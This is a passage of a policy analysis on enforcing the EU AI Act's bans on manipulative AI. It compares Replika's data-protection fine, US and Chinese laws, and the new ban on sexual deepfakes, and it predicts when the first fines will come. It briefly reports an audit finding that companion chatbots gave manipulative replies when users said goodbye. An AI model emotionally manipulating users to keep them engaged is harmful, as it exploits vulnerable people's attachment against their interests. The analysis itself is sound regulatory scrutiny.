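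The B.T. newspaper report *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026) said that Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. This conflicts with the agency's account, possibly because the newspaper was writing about the new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes, while the agency's guide covers only the bans.

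Italy's data protection authority issued a formal warning in May 2026 to Myndoor, a start-up whose software estimated employees' stress from their workplace chat messages. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup* describes the warning as one of the first European actions to invoke both the GDPR and the AI Act. Myndoor paid no fine, and the case was about monitoring workers.

More may be happening out of public view. On 18 November 2026, member states compared their experience of prohibited practices at a meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act. Two days earlier, an advisory forum of companies and civil society groups discussed taking up AI companions as a topic, according to Uuk's November newsletter. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and turns to formal powers if these fail. A company could therefore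 change a manipulative chatbot after a private conversation, with no public record of it.

### What the Commission's review found

The Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of bans needs changing. For its first review, the Commission consulted member states, received 547 responses from companies, organisations and individuals, and searched the OECD's database of AI incidents.

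Most of the member states that took part saw no need to change Article 5, explaining that they had little practical experience of it. That was reasonable in 2025, when enforcement had not begun. But if governments gave the same answer every year, they would be using the lack of cases to justify keeping a rule that wasn't producing any.

The database contained 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. The Commission selected about 30 percent for closer study. About two-thirds of those, or roughly 750 incidents, either fell under Article 5 or seemed close enough to its bans to need checking. This figure is a weak guide to how often companies break the law, because the database collects press reports from around the world and some were too brief to classify. The Commission's examples of incidents that Article 5 already covered were live biometric identification and emotion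 recognition at work, neither of which involves manipulation.

The Commission considered that the manipulation bans already cover "the most harmful" AI-driven dark patterns and addictive designs, and potentially the most harmful self-help chatbots. It identified no product that met all the conditions. For milder designs, it pointed to consumer law and the Digital Services Act.

It also thought the bans could cover scams, such as a deepfake that imitates a relative, if the victim's financial loss is significant. Scams fit Article 5 better than most other manipulation because the deception is obvious, the loss appears on a bank statement, and it is easy to show that the victim would not otherwise have paid. But police can already charge the scammer with fraud, so Article 5 would be most useful against a company that knowingly supplied the tool.

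### Replika's fine under data protection law

An authority can act on worries about manipulation without having to prove it, as Italy did with the companion app Replika. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika's American maker, Luka, to stop using Italians' personal data because it was concerned about the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

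The fine rested on data protection law. Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, and its age checks were inadequate. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) also highlights the problem with the age checks. An official can test an age check by opening an account. An Article 5 case would have required the authority to show that Replika had changed someone's decision or caused an illness, but the data protection case did not.

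The drawback is that a data protection case leads to data protection remedies. Luka could satisfy the authority by checking ages and rewriting its privacy notice, without changing the chatbot's emotional appeals to adults. In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, 31 percent of Replika's replies to a farewell were manipulative.

A fine under Article 5 might not even have been larger. The maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies Article 99 of the Act uses whichever is lower. A company of that size with a turnover of €50 million could be fined at most €3.5 million, less than Luka was. The GDPR has no such rule and allows fines of up to €20 million for the most serious breaches, even for a tiny company. The Act's headline maximums are therefore a poor guide to the fine a start-up selling AI companions could face.

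### Laws in Texas, California and China

Other governments' rules on manipulative AI require proof of different things. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The state must prove intent, which will be difficult if nobody asked the system to behave that way, but it doesn't have to show that the system distorted a decision or that anyone came to harm. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so enforcement depends on that office having the time and interest to bring a case.

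California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, also took effect in January 2026. Most of its requirements are easy to check. An app must tell people they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, publish its procedure for dealing with users who mention suicide, and, every three hours, remind users it knows are children to take a break. An early version of the bill would have banned unpredictable rewards that keep people talking, but legislators removed that part.

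People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus their lawyers' fees. As Mills points out in the August article, they do not have to wait for a regulator. If 5,000 teenagers each had one valid claim, the company would face at least $5 million in damages, enough to interest a law firm. Each teenager would still have to show an injury, and staying up too late might not be enough.

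American families have already sued without a special law. Companion platforms settled five wrongful-death cases in roughly the 14 months before August 2026, according to Mills, who also mentions a 67-page complaint asking the FTC to act. Settlements establish no legal rule, and a grieving parent has a much stronger reason to sue than an ordinary user who feels guilty about logging off.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI that contained the kind of narrow requirement Article 5 lacks. The draft required providers of emotional companionship to offer an easy way to exit, stop when a user asked to leave, and not obstruct anyone's departure. It also forbade them to use emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions, a rule about as vague as Article 5. Because the same officials would enforce both rules against the same companies, comparing them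 would be a good test of whether precise wording leads to more cases.

### How Article 5 scores

The comparison of older rules suggested that authorities enforce a ban more often when they can see the breach and don't have to prove what happened in someone's mind. It also helps if somebody has a good reason to complain and politicians support the officials. The table applies these features to the two manipulation bans and to the bans that took effect on 2 December 2026.

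| Feature | Manipulation and exploitation, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, since December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible evidence of a breach | The words or images, yes; the effect and the harm, rarely | Yes, the output itself |
| Proof of an effect on the mind | Yes | No |
| Proof of harm | Significant harm, actual or likely | No |
| Who can bring a case | AI Office and national authorities | The same |
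| Victims' reward for complaining | No compensation under the Act | The same, but they have a strong wish to stop the images |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7 percent of turnover | The same |
| Political cover | Strong for children and scams, weaker for ordinary persuasion | Strong |
| Easier substitute laws | Consumer, data protection and platform law | Some criminal and platform law |

The manipulation bans resemble the English law on wills more than they resemble ROSCA, because the authority has to show that the influence worked or was meant to work, and no presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company. The bans have better political support than the FTC had in 1978, because hardly anyone will defend a chatbot that drives a child towards self-harm. That support could weaken quickly if an authority used the same ban against a popular shopping app.

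The law, authorities and penalties are the same in both columns, so the burden of proof is the obvious possible explanation for any difference in the number of cases over the next few years. The comparison will be unusually well controlled, although the subjects differ and sexual images of real people provoke far more anger than an emotionally manipulative chatbot.

### The bans on sexual deepfakes

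The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the new prohibition as the ninth in Article 5. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its two parts. One bans intimate images, video and audio made without the person's consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

A woman who finds a fake nude picture of herself recognises her own face and knows that she never agreed to it. In Felstiner and colleagues' terms, she can name the injury immediately and only has to find out whom to blame. The official who receives her complaint can test the app with a photograph of a colleague who agrees to the test but, as part of it, withholds permission for the image.

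These bans will have their own problems. The people who run nudification apps can hide behind foreign companies and reopen under a new name, so an authority may easily prove a breach and still collect nothing. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), which announced that the ban had taken effect, referred to "nudification apps", against which a breach is easier to prove. Larger companies that offer general image generators would be much easier to find but harder to convict, because they will probably argue that a few users tricked the system despite reasonable safeguards.

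### Four predictions

Past cases suggest roughly how long a first decision might take. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its case, and Europe's consumer authorities took two years to get promises from Temu. The FTC's case against Amazon took more than four years. If the AI Office had opened a manipulation case on the day it received its powers and moved at the pace of the X case, it would reach a decision in August 2028.

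The four predictions below follow from that timing and the features in the table. The percentages are rough judgements, included so readers can check later how accurate they were.

1. **No fine for manipulation by the end of 2027 (about 90 percent likely).** No authority, national or European, will have fined anyone under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) by 31 December 2027. A single fine by a small national authority would prove this wrong.
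2. **Other laws will come first (about 75 percent).** By 31 December 2028, a European authority will have fined a company, or accepted binding commitments from it, over the way a chatbot pressures users or fosters their attachment. It will have done so under consumer, data protection or platform law, before any final decision under the manipulation bans.
3. **The first Article 5 fine will concern something else (about 80 percent).** It will probably punish sexual deepfakes, or perhaps emotion recognition at work.
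4. **The first final decision on manipulation will involve children or large financial losses (about 75 percent).** A case about a lonely adult who spends too many hours with a companion will come later, if it comes at all.

The second prediction relies mostly on existing laws. An authority could already challenge a subscription app's emotional appeals as an aggressive practice under the 2005 directive. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would make consumer cases easier, but probably not before 2029.

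The AI Act also has its own alternative to the ban. Companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models must address the risks those models pose, and the Commission's August announcement lists "harmful manipulation" among them. A case under this duty would be much easier to prove, because the AI Office could ask whether a company had studied that risk and would not have to show that its model had manipulated anyone. The maximum fine is lower, at €15 million or 3 percent of turnover. The Commission has already used similar duties under the Digital Services Act to challenge Meta.

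The fourth prediction follows from the harm threshold, which in practice is lower for children. Financial loss is easier to measure than dependence. Officials also have political reasons to start with victims almost everyone wants to protect.

### Why the predictions may be wrong

Chat logs are the best reason to expect better enforcement of Article 5 than of older bans. People rarely write down what a daughter says to her mother about a will, but a chatbot's conversations are already in writing, often with the time of every message. If a teenager harmed himself after months of talking to a companion chatbot, investigators could read how it answered when he mentioned friends, school or going to bed.

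Investigators could learn more from the logs of many users than from a single tragedy. If a company changed its chatbot's replies to farewells in March, they could compare how late people stayed up in February and April. They would have to allow for other changes, but the comparison could turn the most difficult part of the case into a statistical question.

The AI Office can also demand documents. Wilson Sonsini lists powers to request information, obtain access to general-purpose models and order corrective measures, and notes that a company can be penalised just for answering inaccurately. Amazon's own memos badly damaged its defence over Prime, and the FTC had to fight to get them. With access to a model, officials could repeat the De Freitas audit on a much larger scale. An office with a few dozen staff could do this with little effort, which weakens the argument that it is too small.

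Employees may also come forward. When the Commission began enforcement, it opened a complaint tool for the public and a secure whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. An engineer with a copy of a relevant experiment could quickly give officials the kind of evidence that the FTC took years to get from Amazon. However, the complaint tool covers only the providers that the AI Office supervises, so users of many smaller apps depend on whatever their own country provides.

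Time limits will not help companies much. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules from October 2026 that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Investigators could therefore wait for a long study of users, which suits cases where harm builds up slowly. They would also have one less reason to hurry, which makes the first prediction more likely to hold.

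Large fines are a weaker reason to doubt the predictions. A maximum fine of 7 percent of turnover would give a company the size of Meta a reason to settle early. But smaller companies face a lower cap, and the Commission wants the bans read narrowly partly because the fines are so high. The older records show little sign that high maximum fines lead to cases.

A public tragedy could speed up enforcement more than any legal power. The studies of the American securities regulator found that critical press coverage and lawsuits make an investigation more likely. Civil society groups and some members of the European Parliament are already asking EU leaders for full enforcement of the Act, according to Uuk's November newsletter. If a European child died after conversations with a chatbot and the transcript became public, officials would face great pressure to use the Act's ban on manipulation,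 even if a consumer protection case were easier to win.

A small case that nobody is watching for is most likely to prove the first prediction wrong. The two-year estimate comes from investigations of very large companies, which can afford to contest every step. A national authority might need only months to act against a telephone sales firm that used a cloned voice to frighten pensioners out of their savings, because it would have a recording and a bank statement, and the firm would have few lawyers. Denmark has already finished its first round of inspections.
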